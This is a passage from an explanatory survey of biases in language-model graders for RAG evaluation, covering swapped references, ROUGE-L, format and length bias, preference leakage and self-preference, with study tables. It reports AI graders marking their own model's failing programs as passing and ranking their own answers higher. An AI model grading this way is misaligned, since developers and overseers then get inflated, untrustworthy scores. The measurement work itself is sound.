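3. GPT-4o wrote two candidate answers in full sentences. One agreed with the original reference and the other with the swapped one.
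4. The grader assessed both candidates against the original reference, and then both against the swapped reference.

One question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The random swap replaced the original reference, Shere Khan, with Bing Russell, an American actor. Given the swapped reference, the grader should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan". A plausible swap, by contrast, changed "volcanoes" to "glaciers" for a question about what Iceland is made up of.

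For N questions with the same kind of reference, accuracy is

accuracy = (matching answers accepted + non-matching answers rejected) / 2N

A grader that marked every answer incorrect would score 50%, and so would one that accepted everything.

Lee and colleagues tested thirteen graders. With the original references, all scored between 92% and 99.5% on the SciQ questions used for random swaps. With the swapped references, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. For eight of the graders, the table splits the SciQ results after random swaps into the two kinds of verdict.

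| Grader | Accuracy with swapped reference | Matching answers accepted | Non-matching answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 35% | 47% | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36% | 30% | 42% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49% | 15% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 14% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 32% | 81% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 58% | 93% | 24% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 85% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 99% | 92% |

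GPT-4o accepted 14% of the answers that matched the swapped reference and about the same share of those that contradicted it, so its verdicts had almost no relation to whether an answer agreed with the reference. Qwen-2.5-72B did worse than a grader that gives every answer the same verdict. It accepted 77% of the answers that contradicted the reference, which were the factually true ones, and rejected about half of those that matched it.

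### Why the graders overruled the reference

Lee and colleagues attribute these results to a conflict between the reference and what the graders had learned in training. Several comparisons support this explanation. Graders did worse when the swapped reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. They did better on facts that change quickly, which a model is probably less certain about, than on facts that never change. The researchers also read 50 of GPT-4o's explanations from cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the model had explicitly set the reference aside in favour of its own knowledge.

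In a further test, the researchers used the grader's own wrong answer as the swapped reference. The gap between original and swapped references almost disappeared, so the graders could follow a false reference if they already believed it. But disagreement alone was evidently not enough to make them overrule a reference. The test used only questions on which the grader's answer disagreed with the original reference, and the graders followed the original references about equally well. Graders probably overrule a reference only when they are confident in their own answer or the reference looks absurd.

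The absurdity of a wrong reference seems to matter, because plausible swaps lowered accuracy less than random ones for almost every grader. On SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy was 77.1% after plausible swaps and 49.8% after random ones. Most accidental errors in a reference, such as a wrong year or a confused definition, are more like plausible swaps, so the figures for random swaps overstate how often graders would overrule an ordinary wrong reference.

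Better instructions helped only a little. Telling GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference reduced the drop on SciQ after random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Worked examples made no real difference. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, apparently because reasoning gave it more opportunity to detect that "Bing Russell" could not be right. But the same request reduced the drop after plausible swaps on all four question sets.

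Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem is a fundamental limitation of model graders and that greater capability does not remove it. The evidence is strong for ten of the thirteen graders, because each lost at least 41 points on SciQ after random swaps. The other three were trained to reason before they answer, and two of them did much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, with either kind of swap. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ, compared with 49.3 for the plain version, and at most 7.2 on any other set.

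That makes the general conclusion too broad. It would be more accurate to say that most graders without reasoning training fail this test and that the strongest grader in the study nearly passes it. But reasoning training alone was not enough. The small reasoning model, Qwen-3-4B, lost 40 points on SciQ. It accepted 93% of the answers that matched the swapped reference but also 76% of the true answers that contradicted it, as if support from either the reference or its own knowledge were sufficient.

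### What this means for private and recently changed documents

A grader that relies on what it learned in training instead of the reference is a particular problem for RAG, where the documents often differ from what models learned in training. Suppose a clinic lowers its maximum daily dose of a common painkiller from the usual 4 grams to 3. One system retrieves the new rule and answers "3 grams". Another doesn't use the documents and answers "4 grams" from its training. The reference is "3 grams", but a grader that relies on its training marks the first answer incorrect and the second correct, so the test rewards the system that didn't use the documents.

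How likely this is depends on how strongly the grader's knowledge conflicts with the document. Three cases are worth separating.

Some facts, such as the name of an internal project or the terms of a contract, exist only in private documents. A grader has no competing knowledge of these facts, so it has little reason to overrule the reference. The same applies to LIT-RAGBench, which uses invented companies and products, so the poor results of its grader, GPT-4.1, on swapped references are not much of a concern there. But without knowledge of the subject, a grader also cannot detect a wrong reference, so its verdicts are only as good as the references, as was the case in *No Free Labels* for questions that the graders could not answer.

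Other facts are public but have changed since the grader's training. Graders often accept a true reference that corrects them, and the data from Lee and colleagues are more reassuring here than their conclusion. The FreshQA answers dated from August 2025, and GPT-4o's own answers disagreed with the original references on 200 of the 452 questions, though some of these disagreements may have been a matter of wording. GPT-4o still accepted about 97% of the candidate answers that matched the original references and rejected only about 15. Even if all of these rejections were among the 200 questions, it accepted more than 90% of the matching answers to those questions. In *No Free Labels*, GPT-4o also reached high agreement with human references on questions it had got wrong.

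The hardest case is a document that conflicts with what the grader would confidently answer without it, as the one with the clinic's dose does. The closest experiments used plausible swaps, after which GPT-4o rejected 20% to 40% of the answers that matched the reference, depending on the question set, while GPT-5 rejected less than 0.5%. For such documents, the choice of grader can therefore matter more than the wording of the prompt.

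A grader that overrules its reference can help the developer. In the annuity example, GPT-4o gave the right verdict only because it ignored the reference, and a grader that reliably ignored wrong references would repair some of the damage in the example with systems A and B. But the developer sees only the score and cannot tell whether the grader corrected an error or introduced one. Krumdick and colleagues avoided this problem by instructing their human graders to grade as if the reference were correct and to record any suspected error in a separate note. A model grader could do the same, and people could then check the references it flagged.

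This works only if the grader follows the instruction. A team can test that on its own questions by replacing a few dozen references with plausible false ones, writing one answer that matches each false reference and one that matches the original, and counting how often the grader's verdict agrees with the false reference.

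## How wording and style shift a score

An answer's form can make its score unfair even when the reference is correct and the grader follows it. An overlap measure gives higher scores to answers whose wording is closer to the reference. A model grader may give higher scores to answers of a certain length, format or tone, whatever the reference contains. Rewording the reference changes an overlap score but doesn't remove a model grader's bias towards bullet points, so the two problems need different tests.

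### When the candidate is worded like the reference

ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both answers in the same order, even if other words stand in between. If that sequence has L words, the candidate n words and the reference m words, then

P = L / n, R = L / m

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R) = 2L / (n + m)

The score is 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 if they have no word in common.

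Suppose a company gives its staff 30 days to claim travel costs. A language model reads the policy and writes this reference: "Employees must submit their expense claims within 30 days of the end of the trip." It has 15 words. Three systems answer the question:

| Candidate answer | n | L | P | R | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, similar phrasing: "Employees must submit expense claims within 30 days of the end of their trip." | 14 | 13 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
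| Correct, different phrasing: "After getting back, staff have 30 days to claim their costs." | 11 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Wrong, similar phrasing: "Employees must submit their expense claims within 90 days of the end of the trip." | 15 | 14 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The wrong answer scores highest because it differs from the reference in only one word, the deadline, and ROUGE-L gives every word the same weight. The first correct answer scores slightly lower because it moves the word "their". The second shares only the sequence "30 days" with the reference.

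A system is more likely to phrase its answer like the reference if it runs on the model that wrote the reference or copies from the same passage. Systems share errors with the reference for the same reasons. In *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024) suspect that when a reference summary copies sentences from the source, many of the matches between it and a system's summary come from copying rather than from the important ideas. They cite a translation experiment in which Freitag and colleagues (2020) paraphrased the references. BLEU scores fell sharply but agreed better with human judgement.

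Overlap measures can still rank systems sensibly if chance differences in wording average out over many answers. Gigant and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with human ratings of how well summarisation systems captured the main ideas. The correlation was 0.47 for news articles, 0.72 for scientific papers and 0.90 for government reports. With Gemini 1.5 Flash as grader, it was 0.88, 0.76 and 0.63 respectively, so neither method was better on all three. Averaging doesn't help, though, if one system regularly phrases its answers like the reference and another does not.

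### Length and format

A capable model grader should easily distinguish 30 days from 90, but its score may also depend on features of the answer unrelated to the reference.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured how formatting and length shift a grader's verdict, using pairs of answers with the same content, so the right verdict was always a tie. In one set, one answer was plain prose and the other used Markdown, the markup for headings, bold type and lists. In another, a model had padded one answer to about 2.8 times the length of the other without adding facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the Markdown (or longer) answer minus the share in which it chose the other. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and 1 means the grader chose the Markdown (or longer) answer every time.

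| Grader | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Soumik showed the Markdown answer in both positions, so order cannot explain the result. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it in 53% of the same pairs, and the other four graders chose it in 73% to 97%. The human figure is rough because it comes from so few people and pairs, but the gap is wide for most of the graders, which suggests that they don't prefer Markdown just because it is easier to read. Asking the graders to reason step by step reduced the format bias but did not remove it. The bias fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

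The effect of length is less consistent. Three of the graders favoured padded answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured unpadded ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was better. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the graders chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of pairs.

These scores can matter a lot when two systems are close. Suppose the systems give equally good answers to 30% of the questions, and only one of them uses Markdown. A grader with a format bias of 0.68 would give that system a net lead of about 20 percentage points from those questions (0.30 × 0.68).

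Padded answers are artificial, but Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of twelve graders with those of human annotators on *PRIMEAPE*, a set of 2,205 pairs of ordinary model answers in seven languages. The graders chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the annotators in 60.2%. When judging overall quality, graders and annotators chose the longer answer about equally often if the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but the graders chose it 9.1 percentage points more often if one answer was at least twice as long. Longer answers tend to have more content, so some of this gap may reflect disagreement about content.

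The gap also depended on which quality the grader judged. It was 6.5 points for naturalness but only 1.4 for relevance, which Mikhailov and colleagues define as completing the user's request. That is encouraging for RAG, where graders mostly check content. The graders in both studies also compared two answers without a reference. When two answers have the same content, a grader can choose between them only by form, but a reference gives the grader specific facts to check, such as a deadline of 30 days. The effect is therefore probably smaller for one-word verdicts on short factual answers than for marks from 1 to 5 on long ones, but these experiments did not test that.

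A team with human labels can measure length bias on its own data. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of graders for questions about images, defines it as

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

If a grader picks the better answer in 90% of the pairs where it is longer and in 70% of those where it is shorter, its length bias is 0.20. Overall accuracy can hide this bias. The same study examined a related preference for the more informative answer, which favored the wrong answer in 32% of the pairs in one test set. Graders were more than 65% accurate on that set, but did only slightly better than guessing when such pairs made up half of it.

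### Tone

The evidence on tone is thinner, and the best figure for confidence comes from human votes. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. A language model marked which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as confidence. The researchers then calculated the trait's *strength* as Cohen's kappa between these marks and the users' votes, multiplied by the share of pairs in which the trait distinguished the answers.

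Confident statements had a strength of 0.10, close to factual correctness at 0.11. Structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16) were stronger. Answers that admitted uncertainty did slightly worse, at −0.05. These are correlations, and a confident answer may also be the correct one. Still, they show that agreement with human votes is weak evidence that a grader rewards accuracy.

Findeis and colleagues also compared GPT-4-Turbo's preferences with those of four groups of annotators, two of them experts. The preference for length had a strength of 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo, against 0.30 to 0.37 for the annotators. The figures for structured formatting were 0.29 against 0.22 to 0.26, and those for formal language were 0.17 against 0.10 to 0.13. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were therefore the same as the annotators' but slightly stronger. This may be because developers train models on human feedback,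 which favours these traits.

*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes two more risks. A grader may mistake polite or emotional wording for quality, and it may give credit for citing research or an expert even when the citation is irrelevant or invented. The second risk is greater in RAG because many systems cite their sources in every answer.

### Preference leakage

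A grader can also favour a system because of where the system's training data came from. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes this bias in cases where one model writes the training data for a second, smaller model and then grades the smaller model's answers. The smaller model picks up features of the larger one's style, and the larger one may reward them. This differs from self-preference, in which a grader favours answers from its own model.

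The experiment had four steps.

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts.
2. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. They did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B.
3. Two copies of the same small model, trained on data from different large models, answered questions from two public test sets.
4. Both of those large models then graded the answers, choosing the better one in each pair.

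For each copy, Li and colleagues took its win rate under the related grader and its average win rate under both graders, and calculated

excess = (win rate under the related grader − average win rate) / average win rate

Each copy's excess is the percentage by which its win rate under its related grader exceeds its average win rate under both graders. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two copies' excesses. If each copy wins 60% of comparisons under its related grader and 40% under the other, its average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

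| Large models | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If two copies are equally good, a score of 23.6% means each wins about 62% of comparisons under one grader and 38% under the other. Three large models are too few to show how common the bias is, although Li and colleagues conclude that it is widespread. Every large score involves Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the effect was practically absent between GPT-4o and Llama.

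The effect was weaker when the grader was less closely related to the models that produced the data. With Mistral 7B and data from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score dropped from 23.6% to 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The effect also depended on how the small model learned. When the researchers put four sample answers in the prompt instead of training the model on them, the score was −2.7%.

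For a RAG team, the main risk is therefore training a small generator on a large model's answers and then using that model, or a closely related one, as the grader. Using a few of the large model's answers as examples in a prompt looks much safer. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as those in mathematics, and higher on writing and programming. Many RAG questions have definite answers, and a reference should further reduce the influence of the grader's preferences, though the experiment did not include references.

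### Separating style from content

A paraphrase shows how much of a score depends on the wording of the reference. In the travel example, a person could reword the reference as "Staff have 30 days after a trip to claim their costs." The facts are the same, but the ROUGE-L scores are very different:

| Candidate answer | Original reference | Reworded reference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, similar phrasing | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
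| Correct, different phrasing | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Wrong, similar phrasing | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Using references from several models reduces the influence of any one model's habits, but it doesn't make an overlap measure reliable. Averaging the scores over both references still puts the wrong answer above a correct one, and taking each candidate's better score puts the wrong answer first again. Different models will also select different facts. If a system scores higher with one model's references than with another's, the cause could be the wording or the content, and only testing with a paraphrase that keeps the same facts can show which.

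To test the grader's own preferences, a team has to change the candidate answer and keep the reference fixed. It can turn a stored answer into a list or pad it, then grade both versions. If the rewriting kept the meaning, any difference in score is due to form.

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test in which graders saw the same answer with and without a bullet in front of it and had to pick the more faithful version. The result depended on the length of the text after the bullet. The test also showed the two versions in a fixed order, so a preference for one position could be mistaken for a preference about format. Soumik avoided this problem by reversing the order.

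To find out which features caused preference leakage, Li and colleagues had a small model, Qwen 3 8B, remove the style, the format or the characteristic wording from the answers before Gemini 2.0 graded them. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the style, 9.8% without the format and 11.2% without the wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to about 14.5% without the style or the format, and barely fell without the wording. Surface features explain part of the effect, but much of it remained after each change. In a separate test on pairs with human labels, paraphrasing the answers did not reduce the bias. A rewriting model also leaves its own style in the answers, so it should be unrelated to both the grader and the systems under test.

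### Replacing the model that writes the test

Two studies outside RAG checked whether a test favours the model that generated it, and both report little or no effect.

For *ROLECONFLICTBENCH*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to write 13,914 short stories about people torn between two roles, such as a scientist with an experiment to run and a family event to attend. The model under test chooses which role should come first, and its score measures how far its choices depart from the urgency of the two situations. A lower score is better, and random choices would score 50. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a second version of the test.

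| Model under test | Stories by GPT-4.1 | Stories by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.1 | 66.3 | −5.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 | 73.5 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.5 | 75.5 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.4 | 79.3 | −1.1 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash comes first even on GPT-4.1's stories. Shin and colleagues conclude from this that the generating model clearly has no advantage. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.8 points higher on its own stories than on GPT-4.1's, while the other three models moved by about one point or less, and its lead over GPT-4.1 grew from 1.2 to 7.2 points. An advantage for the generating model would produce this pattern, although a single swap cannot rule out other causes.

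*AutoCodeBench* contains 3,920 programming problems that DeepSeek models wrote and filtered. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five models on a sample of 3,600 problems before and after two filters. One filter removed easy problems, and in the other DeepSeek-R1 removed faulty ones. DeepSeek-R1 gained 7.5 points from its own filtering, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 7.0 and OpenAI's o3 gained 6.8. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the problems, fell from third place to fourth over the two filters. Chou and colleagues conclude that any advantage for DeepSeek models is minimal. Their test supports this only for the filters, because any advantage from writing the problems would already be present in the first measurement, and no other model wrote a set for comparison.

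Both results suggest that a model may find its own questions somewhat easier in a generated RAG test, but that this does not necessarily change the ranking. They provide almost no evidence about reference answers, because neither test compares an answer with a written reference or asks a model to grade it. In *RoleConflictBench* the answer is a choice between two roles, and in *AutoCodeBench* a computer runs the submitted program to see whether it works. A familiar phrase or a neat list therefore could not have earned any system a point.

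## Graders that favour answers from their own model

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own model's answers higher than their quality warrants. It can arise whenever the same model is both the grader and one of the systems being tested, as GPT-4.1 was in LIT-RAGBench. It can change a ranking because it raises the scores of only that model and closely related models.

A model's bias towards its own answers is hard to measure because those answers may be better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer medical questions and rank all the answers. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above the competing one in 99.4% of comparisons. The other seven graders also ranked Opus first overall, so that figure may partly reflect the quality of its answers.

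### Comparing the grader with outside graders

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate quality from bias by subtraction. Suppose grader A compares its own answer with one from model B. Let δ be the quality gap between the two answers and b the grader's bias towards its own. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Averaged over all questions, A's answers then win

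w = average of σ(δ + b) under grader A

w* = average of σ(δ) under an unbiased grader

DBG score = w − w*

If the answers are equally good (δ = 0) and b is 0.4, A's win rate rises from 50% to 60%, and the DBG score is 10 percentage points. If A's answers are much better (δ = 2), the same bias raises the win rate only from 88% to 92%. Scores from evenly and unevenly matched pairs are therefore not directly comparable.

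No grader is known to be unbiased, so the researchers used the combined verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the standard. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while the three outside graders chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen's DBG score, the first rate minus the second, was therefore −2.2 points, which is no sign of self-preference. Llama chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so a comparison of Qwen's and Llama's verdicts alone would have suggested self-preference.

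The outside verdict is only a rough standard, since it matched the human annotators' judgments on 74 of 100 pairs. A DBG score of two or three points therefore means little.

Large DBG scores can mislead too. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, scored 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, while the 14B version scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. But a grader choosing at random would pick its own answers half the time. If those answers deserved to win only 8% of comparisons, its DBG score would be 42 without any self-preference.

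In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) first test whether each grader can recognise the better answer when the gap in quality is large, and exclude those that succeed less than 80% of the time. The remaining graders choose between answers of nearly equal quality. The researchers then compare how often each grader picks its own answer with a baseline from pairs that exclude its answers. Across 20 models, more capable graders were not less biased, and some of the strongest had a pronounced preference for their own answers.

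"Equal quality" is also approximate here. Two outside graders scored every answer from 0 to 10, and a pair of answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. The two graders' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 on average.

### Comparing error rates

Outside graders are unnecessary when a program can determine the right verdict. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used LiveCodeBench, in which models write programs and a computer tests them. They turned each test into a yes-or-no criterion and had twelve models judge whether each program met it. For grader J and programs by model G, the error rate is

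O(J, G) = failed tests that J marks as passed / all tests that G's programs fail

The self-preference ratio is O(J, J) divided by the average of O(J, G) over models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives the results for six of the graders.

| Grader | Own failures marked as passed | Other families' failures marked as passed | Ratio | Correct verdicts overall |
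|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 97% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 | 77% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 65% |

GPT-5 was the most accurate grader and had by far the highest ratio, so high accuracy does not rule out self-preference. The effect on its score was much smaller than the ratio suggests, because its programs failed only 337 of more than 5,600 tests. It wrongly passed 128 of those failures, which adds about two percentage points to its own score, compared with about 0.4 for an average model from another family. Two points can change the order of systems with close scores but are too few to make a poor system look good.

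Some of the difference may arise because a strong model's mistakes are harder for any grader to notice. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one rival at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. This difficulty seems to explain part of the original ratio of 20, but not all.

Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, though. If GPT-5 misread a problem when writing the program, it may misread the problem again when grading and accept the mistake. The score would then be too high even if GPT-5 did not favour its own text, and rewriting the program in another style would not correct the score.

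The evidence was weaker on IFEval, which checks instructions such as "no commas". Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, the researchers had to use a vote of five models as the standard. After correction for each grader's general leniency, GPT-5 gave its own answers 4.6 extra points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave its own 10.9. Self-preference was not universal, since both Llama models were more likely to overrate other families' answers than their own.

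### Eight models rank medical answers

Ansari and colleagues used newer models and 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each of the eight models ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. For each answer, the bias is

bias = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from its own model

Both ranks refer to the same answer, so the difference between them does not come from a model writing better answers. On average, graders placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other graders did. The average ranks below are derived from the study's win rates and overall rankings.

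| Model | Average rank by its own grader | Average rank by the other seven | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

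The figure for Opus is smaller than those for the GPT models partly because the other graders already ranked Opus second on average. It could therefore move up by only about one position, which it did. The Qwen models rarely ranked their own answers first, so a simple win rate would have missed their bias.

Comparing scores between graders can hide self-preference, because a strict grader gives every answer a low score. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the other graders did, but ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Ranks aren't affected by strictness, but they slightly exaggerate the bias, because each outside grader pushes the other answers down when it moves its own up. If all eight graders were equally biased, this effect would account for about an eighth of the 1.22 positions.

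The average bias was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, at about 0.6 positions. The study has no completed assessment by doctors, so it shows that graders disagree about their own answers in a consistent direction, but it can't show which grader is right.

### Recognition, familiar text and model families

Two papers from 2024 proposed the main explanations for this preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that graders can recognise their own text, and that those better at recognising it favour it more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that graders favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, so it could prefer them without recognising them as its own.

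Pombal and colleagues tested whether recognition and predictability explain self-preference in nine open models. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs that a grader identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. The gap was much smaller on IFEval, at 1.16 against 1.09. Recognition may not be the cause, because a grader might also be more likely to identify a program as its own if it looks correct. Predictability could not fully explain self-preference, because the ratio was still 1.48 among the most predictable quarter of the LiveCodeBench programs, where the comparison is fairest.

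Graders can favour their own model's answers without being told which model wrote them. When Ansari and colleagues labelled every answer with its model, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Style has a larger effect on this bias. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style, Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score, which measures the bias, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

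If familiar style or shared habits are part of the cause, a grader should also favour its model's relatives. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CSWBench*, tested this on stories that switch between Chinese and English. Twelve models wrote the stories, and GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded them out of 20. Three people also rated a sample, which allowed the researchers to calculate

residual = grader's score − average human score

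On 180 short stories, GPT-5.6 Sol's residual was 0.45 points higher for its own stories than for those from other families, and 0.52 points higher for stories by two other GPT models. It therefore seems to favour stories from its model family, not just its own. DeepSeek showed no clear bias. The results for long stories are too uncertain to interpret because the sample contained only twelve by each grader.

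Removing GPT-5.6 Sol's scores for all GPT models left the order of the twelve models unchanged, because DeepSeek's scores alone produced almost the same ranking. A bias of 0.52 from one of two graders adds 0.26 to the average, which is more than the 0.11 points by which the lowest-ranked GPT model led the best DeepSeek model on short stories. With a less favourable second grader, the same bias could have decided which model came third.

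### Less self-preference when graders check a source

None of these experiments gave the grader documents to check an answer against. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) did this for RAG by planting errors in the passages.

1. A language model changed one fact in every passage that mentioned it. For example, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became 35%.
2. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the question from the altered passages. Many of their answers repeated the planted error.
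3. The same three models graded every answer against the original passages, without knowing which fact had changed or which model had written the answer.

The main analysis covers 275 questions. For each answer, the researchers calculated

difference = own-model grader's flag − average flag of the other two graders

where a flag is 1 if the grader reports an error and 0 if it does not. Lenient grading of a model's own answers would make the difference negative. Over all answers that contained the planted error, it was −0.5 percentage points, with a margin from −2.7 to +1.7. A large effect is therefore unlikely, though one of two points remains possible.

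This average hides differences of −3.8 points for GPT-5.4, −3.7 for Grok and +6.0 for Gemini. The share of planted errors that each grader caught explains them:

| Grader | In GPT-5.4's answers | In Grok's answers | In Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

Gemini caught the most errors in every set of answers, including its own. All three graders caught errors in their own answers at within about half a point of the expected rate, after adjusting for how many errors each grader catches in general and how easy each model's errors are to catch.

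Less reassuringly, the own-model grader reported a problem 4.3 points less often than the other two graders in answers that had avoided the planted error. Selvam and Ghosh argue that this is not leniency, because their labels recorded only the planted error while the graders looked for any error. A human reviewer checked 25 reports that counted as false alarms under those labels and found that none was a real false alarm. In 22 of them, the grader had found a different, genuine error.

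But if most of these reports were correct, a grader that makes fewer of them may be missing errors in its own model's answers. The reviewer found no missed errors in 31 answers that had passed without a report, but that sample is too small to rule out a gap of four points, so the grader may still be somewhat lenient towards errors that were not planted.

An earlier study examined how models rate and choose passages, which is related to grading but not the same. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B rewrite human-written passages without changing the facts. Both models preferred the rewritten versions when asked to rate passages for general quality. GPT-3.5's preference for its own versions almost disappeared when it was asked to rate how well a passage answered a question.

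But LLaMA's preference for its own versions grew from 0.24 to 0.56 points on a five-point scale on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, so the paper's title overstates the result. When the two models instead had to answer a question from one of two correct passages, neither consistently chose its own. When its own passage contained a false answer and the human passage a true one, each model usually relied on the human passage.

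The exception was when both passages were false. The models then chose their own in 63% to 68% of cases on Natural Questions, but in only 50% to 58% on a second question set. In 75% to 86% of cases, GPT-3.5 also chose passages that a model had written to fit the question.

The formula behind the DBG score suggests why a source helps. When two answers seem equally good, a bias of 0.4 shifts the win rate by 10 points. When one answer plainly contradicts the source, the quality gap δ is large and the same bias has less effect. At δ = 4, it moves the win rate only from 98.2% to 98.8%. When every passage is false, the grader can no longer use the facts to choose between the options, so its preference has more influence again.

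The source must also be easy for the grader to use. The tests in LiveCodeBench are objective, but a grader has to predict what a program will do without running it. Comparing "35%" with "48%" takes only reading. A RAG grader that checks dates and amounts against a passage is closer to comparing percentages, while one that rates clarity or usefulness is closer to the medical rankings. This explanation is an inference, because neither Pombal and colleagues nor Selvam and Ghosh graded the same answers with and without a source.

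### How much the remedies help

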